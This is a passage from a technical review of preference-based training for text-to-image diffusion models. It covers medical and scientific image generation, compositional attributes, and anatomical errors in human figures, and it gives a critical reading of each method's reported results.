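Adding the DPO images to real training photographs raised a small classifier's accuracy from 29.3% to 38.3%. With one-sentence checklists for each disease, accuracy reached only 32.8%. The quality of the expert's instructions evidently mattered, even though the expert did not judge the training images individually.

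*CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) uses no preference labels for chest X-rays. Its reward comes from a medical image-text model, which compares each generated X-ray with a written description, a checklist, the diagnosis and a real X-ray. Two physicians ranked images from several methods for 100 cases without knowing which method had produced each one, and the new method came first in 67%.

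Other results from the same study are more modest. On an automatic measure of clinical correctness, 60.8% of the new X-rays scored below a threshold that a quarter of real X-rays fall below, compared with 68.9% for the best rival method. A classifier trained on real X-rays plus the new images reached 57.0% accuracy, barely above the 56.6% with the best rival method's images. Chung and colleagues also tried a version of the skin study's DPO method that used a different judge. It scored below ordinary fine-tuning on all four types of medical image they tested, so the advantage of DPO may depend heavily on the set-up.

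Automatic rewards can also reduce diversity. *JustLLMGRPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a chest X-ray generator with GRPO on a mixture of three automatic radiology scores. The measured match between image and prompt rose from 0.695 to 0.816, but recall, which reflects diversity, fell from 0.614 to 0.080. Recall had risen with the pathologist's feedback.

Cai and colleagues got better results by leaving the generator unchanged and training a language model to rewrite its prompts. The original prompts came from radiology reports, which mention earlier scans and doubts that a single image cannot show. Rewriting them cut an X-ray version of FID from 54.2 to 26.8, kept the match at 0.696 and lowered recall only to 0.498. Most of the gain in FID came from the rewriting rather than the training, since a language model without this training reached 27.6. They caution that the two training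 runs used different amounts of computation, and that a good average match does not show that each finding is correct.

### Scientifically correct scenes

Outside medicine, expert knowledge matters when a prompt implies something it does not state. *Science-T2I* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of such cases from physics, chemistry and biology. Each case has an implicit prompt ("an unripe apple"), an explicit one ("a green apple") and a superficial one that gets the science wrong ("a red apple"). GPT-4o wrote the prompts, image generators produced the correct and incorrect versions, and experts in each field checked the results. The training set has more than 20,000 pairs of images.

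The dataset uses implicit and explicit prompts to separate a generator's ability to infer what a scene should look like from its ability to draw it. Another vision-language model scored 18 generators released between 2022 and 2025, and none reached 50 out of 100 on the implicit prompts. Their scores averaged about 35 points higher on the explicit prompts, so most of the shortfall came from failing to infer the correct scene.

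Li and colleagues turned the pairs into a reward by fine-tuning a version of CLIP to score the correct image above the incorrect one for the implicit prompt. Their model, SciScore, chose the right image in 93.1% of simple test cases and 91.2% of those with complex backgrounds. Ten people with science or engineering degrees scored 87.0% and 86.0%, though a degree does not cover every subject. SciScore's errors were mostly in cases that need specific facts, such as which metal gives which flame colour.

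Li and colleagues then trained FLUX.1 [dev] in two stages. They first fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the dataset to expose the model to correct examples. In the second stage, the model generated two images for each implicit prompt, SciScore selected the better one, and DPO updated the model. Only the part of the image that contained the subject affected the update. Without this restriction, the updates also pushed the model to copy irrelevant backgrounds, and training collapsed or stalled.

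| FLUX.1 [dev] | SciScore, simple scenes | SciScore, complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, implicit prompts | 23.56 | 27.26 |
| After the first stage | 27.43 | 29.49 |
| After both stages | 28.52 | 30.11 |
| Base model, explicit prompts | 32.85 | 34.70 |

The paper's headline improvement of over 50% is the share of the gap between implicit and explicit prompts that training closed in simple scenes:

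(28.52 − 23.56) / (32.85 − 23.56) = 53%

For complex scenes the share was 38%. The raw score in simple scenes rose by 21%.

The second stage did not improve the results without the first. If both images in a pair are scientifically wrong, choosing between them teaches the model very little.

The measured gain is less reliable because SciScore was used both to pick the winners in training and to grade the final model. The main results include no human ratings of the fine-tuned model's images. The improvement is probably real, since SciScore was accurate on separate test pairs, but its size is uncertain and the estimate comes from this one study.

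### Scarce experts and the limits of plausibility

All these designs save experts time. Sun and colleagues asked for a verdict instead of a full checklist, and Wang and colleagues had a program do the checking. In *PrefPaint*, Bui, Phung and colleagues (2025) had doctors click "like" or "dislike" on polyps that a model had painted into images of the colon. The researchers trained the model directly on these votes because a typical hospital lacks the computing power to train a separate reward model.

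With so few experts, it is hard to tell whether a rating reflects the cells or one doctor's habits. Several pathologists had agreed on the cell types in the real bone marrow images, but the paper reports no comparison between raters for the 3,936 synthetic ones. The shift from 38% to 21% for the same base model suggests that the rating standard was not stable. Experts also disagree about real images. In a second skin dataset that Wang and colleagues used, up to three dermatologists assessed each case. The team used the diagnosis with the most weight and discarded ties, which removed some of the hardest cases.

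Even when experts all agree, they can only say that an image looks right. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists took more than three-quarters of diffusion-generated polyps for real or lightly altered photographs. *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* assessed realism and content separately. Three radiologists could not reliably tell synthetic X-rays from real ones, with accuracy between 45% and 58%, but they could diagnose whether the images showed the fracture being studied.

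A synthetic cell image does not show a real patient's cell, so there is no original to compare it with. Correctness can only mean that each image shows the labelled cell type and that the whole set varies as real cells do. A pathologist who looks at one image at a time cannot see that a rare variant is missing from the set. Coverage and the classifier test partly address this problem. The bone marrow images came close to real ones on the classifier test but did not match them. No other study described here repeats that experiment, so its results have been shown for only one dataset and one kind of image.

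The standard is stricter when a model converts one scan of a patient into another, because a true image exists. *MedicalDPO* (2026) is about converting CT scans, which show anatomy, into PET scans, which show tissue activity. A convincing PET image is false if it shows a tumour in the wrong place, so the method defines its preferences by position, intensity and structure instead of general appeal.

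## Attributes and relations taught from pairs of images

Reward-weighted training moves a model towards every image with a score above zero, including images that are wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from pairs of images for the same prompt, moving the model towards the preferred image and away from the other. Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted DPO from language models to image generators in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, clearly makes images more appealing overall. Whether it also teaches attributes ("a red cup and a blue plate") or relations ("a cat on a dog") depends heavily on how researchers build the pairs.

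### From votes to a training loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the winning image w beats the losing image l is sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)). The older approach is to train a reward model on the votes, then train the generator to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. DPO merges these two stages, because the penalised objective has a known best solution:

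p(image) = p_base(image) × exp(r / β) / Z

All the probabilities are for a given prompt. Here p_base is the frozen base model's probability, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation expresses the reward as a ratio of the trained model to the base model:

r = β × log(p / p_base) + β × log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, which both images share, so it cancels when the two rewards enter the Bradley–Terry formula:

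P(w beats l) = sigmoid(β × log[p(w) / p_base(w)] − β × log[p(l) / p_base(l)])

Training the generator to make the recorded votes probable under this formula removes the need for a separate reward model.

A diffusion model cannot supply p(w), however, because an exact value would require a sum over every path from noise to that image. Wallace and colleagues replaced the exact loss with an upper bound that involves one randomly chosen denoising step at a time. They also approximated the model's own path to the image by adding noise to the finished image. Each log ratio then becomes a change in denoising error, d:

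d = ‖ε − ε_new‖² − ‖ε − ε_base‖²

loss = −log sigmoid(−B × (d_w − d_l))

Here ε is the true noise, ε_new and ε_base are the two models' predictions of it, and B combines β with other constants. A negative d means the new model denoises the image better than the base model, which makes it more likely to generate that image. The loss falls when the model improves more on the winner than on the loser.

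The table gives an invented example with B = 2,000, at the low end of the range that worked well for Wallace and colleagues.

| Case | Error on winner | Error on loser | d_w − d_l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1200 | 0.1300 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better on winner, worse on loser | 0.1200 → 0.1198 | 0.1300 → 0.1301 | −0.0003 | 0.44 |
| Worse on both | 0.1200 → 0.1202 | 0.1300 → 0.1305 | −0.0003 | 0.44 |

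The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last one the model has become worse at drawing the preferred image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that this can happen in real training. Their remedy shrinks the push away from the rejected image whenever that push would raise the error on the preferred one.

### What votes for the better image teach

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 851,293 pairs from an enlarged version of Pick-a-Pic. Five paid raters then judged each comparison between its images and the base model's. On 1,632 varied prompts, the trained model won 70.0% of comparisons for overall preference, with similar win rates for visual appeal and fit to the prompt.

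The training images came from older models and were generally worse than SDXL's own. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning images made SDXL worse, but DPO improved it. A model can evidently learn how to improve from a comparison between two images even when both are poor.

DPO does less well on tests of specific properties. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, scored SDXL with and without DPO on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about attributes and relations. With DPO, the score for colour fell from 52.4 to 52.0 and the score for position in the picture fell from 17.9 to 16.3, while the score for number rose from 47.7 to 48.2. Chen and colleagues probably used the DPO model that Wallace and colleagues released, since they used official models in another comparison.

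These findings are compatible. Wallace and colleagues observed that the SDXL images in their published examples all fit the prompt to some degree. Raters who must choose between two images that both fit may pick the more attractive one.

A vote for the better image overall teaches composition only weakly, because the two images differ in many ways and the vote doesn't record which difference mattered. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cup and a blue plate, and the winning image has the right colours, softer light and a tidier background. Training moves the model towards all three. In another pair, the winner may be the prettier image even though its colours are swapped.

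Changing the judge may not be enough to make images more faithful to their prompts. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, generated 16 images per prompt with SDXL, ranked them with one automatic judge at a time, and applied DPO to the best and worst. They measured faithfulness with VQAscore, which uses a vision-language model to estimate whether the image shows the prompt. The trained model beat the base model on VQAscore only 49.3% of the time with a judge of general human preference, 46.4% with a judge of beauty, and 50.6% even with VQAscore itself as the judge. The best and worst of 16 independent images still differ in many ways besides faithfulness.

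### Pairs that differ in one property

Two images that differ in only one property should give a clearer training signal. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiComp, a dataset of such pairs, and BiDPO, a method for training on them. BiComp contains 57,474 original images and 94,502 edited ones. It covers colour, shape, texture, number, spatial relations and non-spatial relations, such as one animal chasing another.

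Programs do all the work:

1. FLUX.1 [dev] generates two to four images for each of 49,725 captions.
2. These images do not always match their captions, so the pipeline writes new ones. One program detects the objects, another outlines them, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL describes them. For number, the detector's count goes straight into the caption.
3. Qwen2.5-VL proposes a different colour or other property, and an image-editing model changes the picture to match.
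4. Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about each image, and the pipeline discards any pair of image and caption that fails.

Image pairs for spatial relations are made differently, because editing software does not reliably rearrange a scene. A language model writes a layout and then alters it, and a separate generator draws an image from each version. The two images may therefore differ in more than the spatial relation.

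Quality control also keeps the scenes simple. Images for colour, shape and texture contain one or two objects, and images for relations contain exactly two. The pipeline drops crowded scenes because detectors work poorly on them. No person checks the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL describes the objects, proposes the changes and judges the results, so an error it makes consistently could pass through all three stages.

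The coverage is also uneven. Colour accounts for 46,006 of the edited images, nearly half, compared with 11,112 for number, 7,919 for spatial relations and 3,647 for non-spatial relations.

### Comparing captions as well as images

Diffusion-DPO compares two images for one caption, while BiDPO keeps the image fixed and compares two captions. For example, one picture might show a red cup, and an edited copy might show the same cup in blue. For the first picture, the loss falls when the model reduces its error, relative to the base model, more under the caption "a red cup" than under "a blue cup". For the edited copy, the loss falls when the reduction is greater under "a blue cup".

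Together, the two comparisons also teach the model which image suits each caption. Each image is right for its own caption, so neither is a bad example. Every comparison has the same picture on both sides, which probably keeps the model from learning to prefer soft light or tidy backgrounds.

When a scene has exactly two objects, BiDPO adds more wrong captions. For "a red cup and a blue plate", these include "a blue cup and a red plate" and "a red cup and a red plate". A model that only detects that red and blue appear somewhere cannot tell the first from the correct caption.

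BiDPO also gives full weight to errors inside the boxes around the edited objects and half weight to errors elsewhere in the image. It does not apply this weighting to number or spatial relations, because they depend on the whole scene.

Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for SDXL on about 42,000 examples from BiComp and 12,000 from VisMin, an existing dataset that adds real-world images. Training took 13 hours on four GPUs. All scores in the table are out of 100.

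| Test | SDXL | SDXL with BiDPO |
|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 53.1 | 71.4 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| T2I-CompBench, non-spatial relations | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| GenEval, counting | 42 | 59 |
| GenEval, position | 11 | 19 |
| GenEval, colours matched to objects | 19 | 22 |
| GenEval, overall | 53 | 62 |

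Attributes improved much more than relations on T2I-CompBench. This is consistent with the data, which has fewer and less tightly controlled pairs for relations. The score for non-spatial relations, which uses CLIP similarity, also distinguishes poorly between models. Every model in the paper's comparison scores between about 28 and 33.

The gain for colour is 20 points on T2I-CompBench but only 3 on GenEval's test of matching colours to objects, so its size is uncertain. The benchmarks use different prompts and different automatic judges, and either difference could explain the gap.

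Another possible problem is that the T2I-CompBench scores are inflated. The main text lists the benchmark's test set as a source of training captions, but the appendix lists the training set. If the main text is right, the model trained on scenes from the test. This wouldn't affect the GenEval gains or the rise from 73.4 to 78.8 on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts.

Complicated prompts remain hard. Liu and colleagues also applied BiDPO to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and tested it on GenEval 2, which groups prompts by how many elements they contain. The score rose from 8.0 to 27.6 for prompts with six elements, but only from 0 to 3.3 for prompts with ten.

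### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues trained SDXL on the same kind of data in several ways:

| Training | T2I-CompBench, overall | GenEval, overall | GenEval, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.6 | 53.3 | 42 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.3 | 52.3 | 37 |
| DPO on image pairs only | 45.6 | 53.0 | 15 |
| DPO on caption pairs only | 13.5 | 4.7 | 1 |
| BiDPO without region weights | 53.1 | 60.7 | 52 |
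| BiDPO with region weights | 54.4 | 62.1 | 56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought no improvement, so the benefit comes from comparing images rather than from exposure to well-captioned ones. DPO on image pairs raised the colour score from 58.9 to 67.4, but its counting score fell by almost two-thirds. The paper does not explain this drop. The edits may have tended to change the number of objects in one direction, teaching the model to prefer fewer or more objects regardless of the prompt. BiDPO prevents this because the edited image is the correct one for its own caption.

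When trained only on caption pairs, the model almost stopped working. It can lower its loss on these pairs by denoising badly under wrong captions, which may then make it denoise badly under correct ones too. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of visual guidance.

Region weights raised the overall score by only about 1.3 points. The paper reports a counting score of 59 in its main results but 56 in the ablation for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points in one category may be noise.

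### Captions, several judges, and groups of images

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* introduced Text Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of captions instead of pairs of images. A language model changed one element of each caption, such as "inside" to "outside", and training favoured the original. Quality degraded after several hundred steps until the researchers capped the error that a wrong caption could contribute. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on captioned images, then applied the method. On 400 test prompts, the result beat the original model on PickScore 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the fine-tuning alone and 77.0% for Diffusion-DPO with synthetic losing images. On the CLIP score, the figures were 56.0%, 52.0% and 54.8%, so the gain in faithfulness was small. Leaving out spatial edits improved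 one version of the method, perhaps because "left" and "right" are ambiguous when a caption does not fix the viewpoint.

Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), by Lee and colleagues, combines reward models that score general preference, faithfulness to the prompt and beauty. Because their scales differ, CaPO replaces each raw score with the image's expected win rate against the other 15 images for the same prompt. It draws winners from the images that no other image beats on all three scores, and losers from those that beat no other image on all three. The loss trains the model to match the gap in calibrated scores, whereas DPO's loss always favors a wider gap. SDXL's overall GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 and its counting score from 0.39 to 0.48, but its position score stayed at 0.15. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, counting rose from 0.56 to 0.63 and position fell from 0.32 to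 0.31.

Group Preference Optimization, by Chen and colleagues, accounts for how much better one image is than another, which DPO ignores. In their test, DPO learned fastest from pairs with the widest gap in reward and slowest from those with the narrowest. Their method therefore scores a group of images generated by the model, then calculates each image's weight by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05 get weights of about 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64. Training moves the model strongly towards the first image and away from the other three almost equally, whereas DPO would treat the difference between 0.07 and 0.05 as a real preference. With groups of 32 images scored by an object detector, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's counting accuracy rose from 41.8% to 61.1%. With text-recognition software scoring the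 images, its accuracy at writing requested words rose from 12.8% to 28.1%.

The same study reports pass@4, the probability that at least one of four images is correct. For counting, this rose from 66.5% to 88.4% with training. Four attempts by the base model still beat one by the trained model, if someone can pick out the correct image. The method also needs some correct images to learn from. Wan2.1, a smaller model, wrote the requested words correctly only 1.1% of the time before training and 2.3% after.

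### One label for every denoising step

Diffusion-DPO applies the preference label for the finished image to every denoising step. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, argue that this can mislead the model, because early steps determine the layout and late steps the detail. They show two images for "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred one arranges the animals correctly, but the rejected one has finer detail and more natural contact between them. DPO still trains the model to avoid the rejected image's late steps, even though they produced good results.

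Their method evaluates each step separately. The model produces several alternative next steps from one half-finished picture, and a version of PickScore adapted to noisy images is used to select the best and worst as the training pair. The process then continues from one alternative, chosen at random, so that the next pair also shares a starting point. Always continuing from the best one ruined the model, probably because it then trained only on unusually good half-finished pictures.

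On SDXL, this raised the average PickScore from Diffusion-DPO's 22.64 to 23.06 and the HPSv2 score from 29.31 to 31.80. The evidence that it improves composition is weaker. The adapted judge was unreliable on very noisy pictures, so Liang and colleagues treated the noisiest quarter of the steps as ties. The method therefore gives no guidance in the earliest steps, where much of the layout forms. When they included those steps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a lower PickScore than before training. A later version of the paper has "aesthetic" in its title, and the gain does seem to be aesthetic.

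Two other results suggest that the noisy steps matter for correctness. When Chen and colleagues trained for counting on only the least noisy steps, accuracy stayed near its starting level, whereas training on only the noisiest steps improved it steadily. Lee and colleagues gave noisy steps more weight in CaPO, and SDXL's win rate on VQAscore rose from 51.8% to 54.6%. Weighting steps is cruder than judging each one, but it doesn't require a judge that can evaluate a partly formed image.

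### What people still contribute

Chen and colleagues cite a cost of $50,000 for collecting Pick-a-Pic and point out that the images in such datasets become outdated as generators improve. Automatic labels avoid both problems and can be more consistent. When Wallace and colleagues relabeled the Pick-a-Pic pairs with PickScore and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the new labels, the model's win rate with human raters rose from 59.8% to 63.3%. PickScore was itself trained on users' votes, so the new labels still reflected human taste.

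CaPO and step-aware optimisation also use judges trained on human choices. In BiDPO, people choose the six properties and the filter's questions, and write the instructions and caption templates, but they do not judge any pair. The lack of human judgement may matter little for a property as plain as colour. It is riskier for relations, where the right description can depend on the viewpoint and a mistaken label is harder to catch.

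Most of the testing no longer involves people either. The results for BiDPO, Text Preference Optimization and Group Preference Optimization come from automatic scores. Lee and colleagues ran a small human study of CaPO, with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, but they asked which image looked better and mentioned fit to the prompt only in the examples. SDXL with CaPO won 54.5% of comparisons against the base model and 52.0% against Diffusion-DPO. If each prompt counts as one majority verdict, margins of that size could easily be due to chance.

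## Human bodies and hands

People don't need expertise to judge anatomy, since almost anyone can spot a sixth finger. But an anatomical error usually covers a small part of the image, so a judgment of the whole image gives little information about it. The methods that most reduce these errors use data or a reward that marks the faulty region.

### What raters count as an error

For *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025), Ma, Cao and colleagues asked annotators to outline each distorted body part and assign it to one of four types: proliferation (extra parts), absence, deformation or fusion. Three people annotated each image, and a pixel counted as distorted if at least two of them marked it. An expert reviewed 100 images and judged more than 90% of them correctly annotated. The type of distortion was harder to settle, and the annotators disagreed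 on it for a third of the distorted regions.

In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) separated badly drawn body parts from missing or extra ones. Their annotators ignored a missing arm if something plausibly hid it or the prompt had asked for it to be missing. Hands accounted for 65% of the badly drawn parts in the validation images.

The most explicit rules come from Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, who wrote them for a vision-language model that judges images:

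| Part | Counts as an error | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Extra fingers, fingers missing without a plausible cause, fingers that branch, melt or fuse | Fingers hidden by a fist, an object or the viewing angle |
| Face | Merged, melted, missing or grossly misplaced features | Uneven pupils or an unusual gaze, if the eye is well formed |
| Body | Impossible joints, extra, missing or detached limbs, limbs that merge into clothing or furniture | Background figures and heavily hidden parts |

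The judge also had to ignore slight blur, artistic style and minor flaws, and to pass an image if unsure. A stricter rule would give a higher error rate for the same generator, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

### Why a score for the whole image misses a bad hand

Most of the distorted regions that Ma and colleagues recorded were small compared with the image. If a hand fills 2% of a picture and the denoising error is spread evenly, halving the error in the hand lowers the average error by only 1%. A slight increase in the background's error could cancel that improvement.

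General preference scores have a similar weakness. Wang, Zhang and Zhang tested whether such scores could separate images with anatomical errors from sound ones. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a faulty image below a sound one. Both ImageReward and HPSv2 fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o did fairly well on images from DALL-E 2, an older generator whose images have many obvious faults, but performed close to chance on images from more advanced generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same weakness in rewards for beauty, preference and prompt faithfulness.

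### An early attempt with human labels

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presented D3PO, a method that uses no automatic scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images for the prompt "1 hand" in groups of seven. Each group started from the same noise, and new noise added during sampling made the images differ. People tagged the deformed hands. D3PO then treated every untagged image as better than every tagged one, so three deformed hands and four normal ones could give 12 pairs.

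The update follows DPO but works on one denoising step at a time, because storing the whole path from noise to image would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory. Like Diffusion-DPO, it applies the finished image's label to every step, the practice that Liang and colleagues criticised.

People sorted 1,000 images in each of five rounds, and the model from each round became the reference for the next. The share of normal hands rose markedly, but Yang and colleagues show the rates before and after training only as a curve, without percentages. They repeated the experiment on Anything v5, which generates anime characters, using 442 prompts. The share of deformed characters fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

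The hand experiment used one prompt for both training and measurement, so it does not show that hands improved in ordinary scenes. The fine-tuned model still drew some deformed hands in the published examples. Most of its hands were open with the fingers visible, so it may have learned partly to prefer an easy pose. The method also needs new human labels in every round, which would be expensive for a wide range of prompts.

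### Better pairs of whole images

*Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization* (Na, Kim and Lee, 2024) replaced the human labels with PickScore. Its method, HG-DPO, generates a pool of images for each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring. Training on these pairs is the first of three stages, because even the best image in a pool may look artificial.

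When Na and colleagues used real photographs as the preferred images in a single stage, the model deteriorated badly, and its FID rose from 37.3 to 112.7. They concluded that photographs differed too much from generated images for the model to make the change in one stage. HG-DPO therefore has a middle stage in which the base model partly redraws real photographs. The resulting images keep the natural pose and composition but have the smoother texture of generated ones. The last stage uses photographs with almost no alteration.

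The full method lowered FID to 29.4 and raised PickScore from 21.7 to 22.6, and people preferred its images to the base model's. The published examples also show better anatomy. However, the main measurements score whole images, so they do not show how much the training reduced malformed hands.

### Damaging one part of a good image

The two images in an HG-DPO pair can differ in pose, clothing and background as well as anatomy. Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by starting from a good image and damaging one part of it, much as BiDPO used edited images to teach colours. They call their method ASAP, for Alignment via Synthetic Anatomical Preferences. It builds each pair in three steps:

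1. **Make a good image.** A program extracts the pose of a person in an existing picture as a skeleton of points and lines. FLUX.1 [dev], with an added network that makes it follow a given pose, draws a new person in that pose. Annotators discard images with implausible anatomy.
2. **Damage one part.** In one version, a program outlines a body part and an inpainting model, which redraws a chosen region of a picture, gives that part a specified error. In the other, a program moves or reconnects points in the skeleton, and FLUX redraws the image from the altered pose and the same caption.
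3. **Check the pair.** Annotators keep it only if the good image is plausible, the error is clear, and the rest of the picture has hardly changed.

Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 candidates and kept 10,652. The two images scored 0.98 outside the damaged regions and 0.53 inside them on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical.

### Concentrating the loss on the damaged region

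ASAP gives more weight to errors in the damaged region of both images:

weighted error = average of (1 + 10 × M) × squared denoising error, where M = 1 inside the region and 0 outside

The rest of the picture keeps its normal weight, so it still contributes to the loss. If a hand fills 2% of the picture, its share of the total weight rises from 2% to about 18%.

As in DPO, the training signal is the gap between the model's progress on the two images, relative to the base model:

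gap = (fall in error on the good image) − (fall in error on the damaged image)

DPO's loss keeps falling as this gap widens. ASAP instead sets a target of 0.01 for FLUX and penalises any distance from it:

loss = (gap − 0.01)²

The table compares the two losses for three invented gaps, using the DPO strength that Li and colleagues chose for FLUX.

| Gap | DPO loss | ASAP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.000036 |
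| 0.010 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.000036 |

At a gap of 0.016, DPO would widen the gap further, while ASAP narrows it. This limits overtraining, but the model can still reach the target gap while getting worse at drawing both images, a problem Fu and colleagues found with DPO.

### How the training methods compare

Li and colleagues tested the models on 500 new prompts, with 100 each for basic anatomy, meaningful gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and full-body poses. Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model from Google, graded each image pass or fail under the rules described above. HPSv3 was one of several checks on overall quality. The results are averages over five seeds.

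| Training | FLUX: images with errors | FLUX: HPSv3 | SDXL: images with errors | SDXL: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.7% | 10.31 | 87.3% | 6.37 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the good images | 39.1% | 10.32 | 82.0% | 7.23 |
| FairHuman | 34.6% | 10.32 | 79.1% | 7.32 |
| HG-DPO, first stage | 37.1% | 10.32 | 80.4% | 7.37 |
| Ordinary DPO on the ASAP pairs | 29.3% | 9.68 | 77.5% | 6.53 |
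| ASAP | 28.9% | 10.36 | 76.4% | 7.45 |

FairHuman is a fine-tuning method with separate objectives for the whole image, the hands and the face. The HG-DPO row in the comparison does not fully test HG-DPO, because Li and colleagues could not obtain its original data or the code used to build that data. They rebuilt only the first stage, using their own data, and left out the later stages, which use photographs.

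On FLUX, nearly all of the anatomical improvement came from the damaged pairs. Ordinary DPO on these pairs cut the error rate by 12.4 percentage points, and the new loss cut it by only another 0.4. The new loss mainly helped by restoring image quality, which ordinary DPO had reduced. Li and colleagues also tried to protect quality by stopping DPO early or keeping the model closer to the base model, but either change lost some of the anatomical improvement.

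Ordinary fine-tuning on the good images raised SDXL's HPSv3 score considerably but barely changed FLUX's. FLUX had generated those images, so SDXL probably learned to imitate a stronger generator as well as learning anatomy.

### What makes the pairs useful

To isolate the effect of the pairs, Li and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO on equal numbers of pairs built in four ways:

| Pairs | FLUX: images with errors | SDXL: images with errors |
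|---|---|---|
| Two independent images, ranked by a reward | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Best and worst of a larger pool (HG-DPO, first stage) | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Real photograph and damaged copy | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated image and damaged copy | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Training FLUX on rankings of two independent images barely improved on its base rate of 41.7%. Training on damaged photographs worked better, and training on damaged FLUX images worked best. Generated images beat photographs by 6.3 points for FLUX but only 0.8 for SDXL, which fits the explanation that a model learns best from pairs that resemble its own output.

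Li and colleagues then removed parts of the loss, using FLUX and the same pairs throughout:

| Extra weight on the region | Target for the gap | Images with errors | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 29.3% | 9.68 |
| Yes | No | 28.3% | 9.72 |
| No | Yes | 33.7% | 10.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 28.9% | 10.36 |

The target preserved quality but weakened the anatomical correction, and the extra weight on the region recovered most of the lost correction. Targets of 0.001 or less left more errors, while targets of 0.1 or more lowered HPSv3 with little further gain in anatomy.

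### Human ratings and remaining errors

Eleven people judging the same benchmark found anatomical errors in 45.2% of the base FLUX images and 26.8% of the ASAP images, a larger fall than Gemini-3-Pro had measured. For SDXL, the rate fell from 97.5% to 85.7%. People also preferred the ASAP models more often than the base models in direct comparisons of anatomy.

Human judgments matched those of the automatic judge, Gemini-3-Pro, in 82% of cases. A single Gemini-3-Pro verdict is therefore not very reliable, but the overall improvement is well supported. The human study compared ASAP only with the base models, so the evidence that ASAP beats HG-DPO and FairHuman comes from Gemini-3-Pro alone.

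The improvement was smaller on prompts from Human-Art, an existing dataset. For 1,250 prompts about acrobatics, dance, drama, films and cosplay, the automatic judge found errors in 22.3% of base FLUX images and 17.6% of ASAP images. This is a relative fall of 21%, compared with 31% on Li and colleagues' own benchmark.

ASAP does not teach the model to follow the prompt more exactly. When prompted for a person counting to five, the model may draw a well-formed hand that shows the wrong number. ASAP also works less well when a large area of the base model's image is badly malformed. It may separate some fused fingers without making the whole hand plausible. SDXL's remaining error rate suggests that this kind of training needs a base model that already draws bodies fairly well.

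### Detectors as rewards

A detector can also locate errors during training, without any pairs. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest results for this approach. Its detector gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an artifact. Artifacts include distorted hands and faces, extra limbs, garbled words and watermarks.

Earlier training data contained so many malformed hands that a detector could learn to flag every hand. Wang, Chen and colleagues added real photographs and images from better generators. People labelled about 2,000 hard cases and the detector labelled the easier images, more than a million in total.

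During fine-tuning, the generator produces an image and the detector estimates the probability of an artifact at each pixel. The training program then adjusts the generator to lower this probability wherever it exceeds 0.1. It can do this directly because the detector is a neural network, so the program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the detector's estimates. To save memory, the program traces the calculation back through only the last quarter of the denoising steps.

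| Generator | Images with artifacts, before | Images with artifacts, after | Users who chose the trained model for fewer artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 82.7% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 68.2% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 61.0% |

The first two columns of percentages come from the same detector that guided the training, so they probably exaggerate the improvement. The last column comes from 24 users who compared images from before and after training. A score of 50% would mean no difference. Their choices confirm a smaller gain. On general quality, the same users were almost evenly split.

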